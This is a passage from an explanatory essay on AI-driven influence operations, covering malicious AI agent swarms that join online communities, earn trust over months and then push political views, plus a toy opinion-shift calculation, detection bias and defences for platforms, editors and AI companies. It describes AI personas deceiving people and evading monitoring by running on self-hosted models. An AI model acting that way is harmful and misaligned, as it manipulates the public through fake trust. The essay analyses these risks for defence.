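The main challenge to the bottleneck argument is that AI could build its own distribution by earning people's trust. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that coordinate, persist and adapt as they run an influence operation. They distinguish this from people using AI to write posts and from an operator centrally managing fake personas. They warn that swarms could infiltrate online communities and fabricate consensus.

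Such agents could join a gardening or parenting group, take part for months and learn which contributions people welcome. Doing this with human operators is expensive, but running an AI agent for that long costs little. When the agents later turned to politics, members would hear the same view from several apparently independent people they had come to know, which is how complex contagion spreads best.

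In a hypothetical community of 200 people, everyone starts with an opinion of 50 and a stubbornness of 0.3. Twenty AI personas then join and always argue for 100. If members pay as much attention to each persona as to each other, the personas get 20/220, or 9 percent, of everyone's attention, and the real members settle at an average of 58.8. If each persona gets only a tenth as much attention as a real member, they settle at 51.1. Personas that earned normal standing would therefore shift opinion nearly eight times as far as personas that people mostly ignored.

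It would also blur the distinction between seeding and broadcasting, because it could deliver a message to almost everyone through sources that seem local. It would still be hard to scale, since covering 50 million people in communities of this size would take 5 million working personas. IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts would cover 10,000 people.

Nobody has demonstrated an AI influence campaign that works through opinion leaders. Schroeder and colleagues, writing after the *New York Times* investigation, see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described were autonomous, but there is no sign that their accounts became accepted in real communities. Some organisations are clearly interested. A Lawfare podcast description mentions documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a system that builds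 psychological profiles and generates "resilient personas". Such documents can show what a company wants to build or sell, but not whether people believe the personas.

The risk probably varies from place to place. Schroeder and colleagues focus on African countries with conflicts or weak institutions, using Mali and Ethiopia as cases. In Mali, many competing actors spread information and few institutions check it, while in Ethiopia, digital influence can be part of an organised state strategy. Gaps in AI's training data for African languages could make swarms less convincing there but also harder to detect.

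Nimmo himself warned against complacency in 2024, because operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

### Which campaigns get caught?

What the public knows about these campaigns depends on what investigators can see. OpenAI mostly finds operators who use its products, and it discovered much of the Latin American campaign because the operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid this kind of exposure. Operators who quietly approach a trusted local person may leave no evidence that a platform or AI company could find.

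Uneven detection can make one route look more common than the other. Suppose operators run 50 floods of fake accounts and 50 campaigns that recruit local opinion leaders. If investigators expose 80 percent of the floods and 10 percent of the recruitment campaigns, the public learns of 40 floods and only 5 recruitment campaigns. The lack of known cases involving local leaders like those in the Decatur study is therefore weak evidence that nobody recruits them.

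The distortion may also affect how successful campaigns appear. Investigators can easily find a flood of content that fails in public, and they notice a story that reaches a parliament. They may miss a campaign that moderately shifts opinion in a few hundred private groups, so the record could underestimate such campaigns.

Ratings can also be based on how a campaign appears. In 2024, OpenAI placed the campaign with the AI newsreader in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025, the campaign's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seems to have had more than four retweets.

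No exposed campaign allows a fair comparison between seeding and broadcasting, because none used the same message and budget for each route. Operators choose their own routes, messages and targets. The more skilled ones may prefer to place stories in the media, and would then reach more people partly because of their skill. There are also no control groups in these cases to show whether anyone changed their mind.

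### Defences for each route

Platforms need ways to detect fake accounts that don't depend on how a post reads. Repetitive behaviour used to expose bot farms, but AI has made that sign less reliable, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). Platforms can still make accounts harder to create in bulk and show where they operate. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes a fake journalist from the Iranian operation who claimed to be an American freelance writer. X's transparency information linked his account to an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's placed him in Iran. Operators can learn to hide their location, so location works best as one check among several.

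Editors and researchers are probably the most useful defenders against manufactured authority. Video calls with unknown contributors would have made it harder for the invented journalists to pass as real, though this check may stop working once convincing live fakes become routine. Searching for sentences from the Burke Institute's articles would have shown that most of the articles were copied. AI companies need similar checks before their chatbots treat a new website as a source, because a chatbot can repeat one mistake to a very large audience.

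When a campaign borrows an influencer's authority, the post should disclose who paid for it. That disclosure has to go beyond the immediate sponsor, because a front company can stand between an influencer and a foreign government, as prosecutors say happened with Tenet. Influencers who take large payments would need to find out where the money comes from. Disclosure wouldn't stop unpaid people from repeating a story they believe, which is the last stage of narrative laundering. Quick corrections in the communities where the story is spreading would therefore still matter.

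Swarms would combine several of these problems, and Schroeder and colleagues propose defences at every level, from training data and AI models to platforms, civic institutions and regional cooperation. These include monitoring by AI companies, but that can't cover models that operators run themselves. Platforms and community moderators would have to detect agents running on those models by their behaviour, even when the agents act like helpful members for months.
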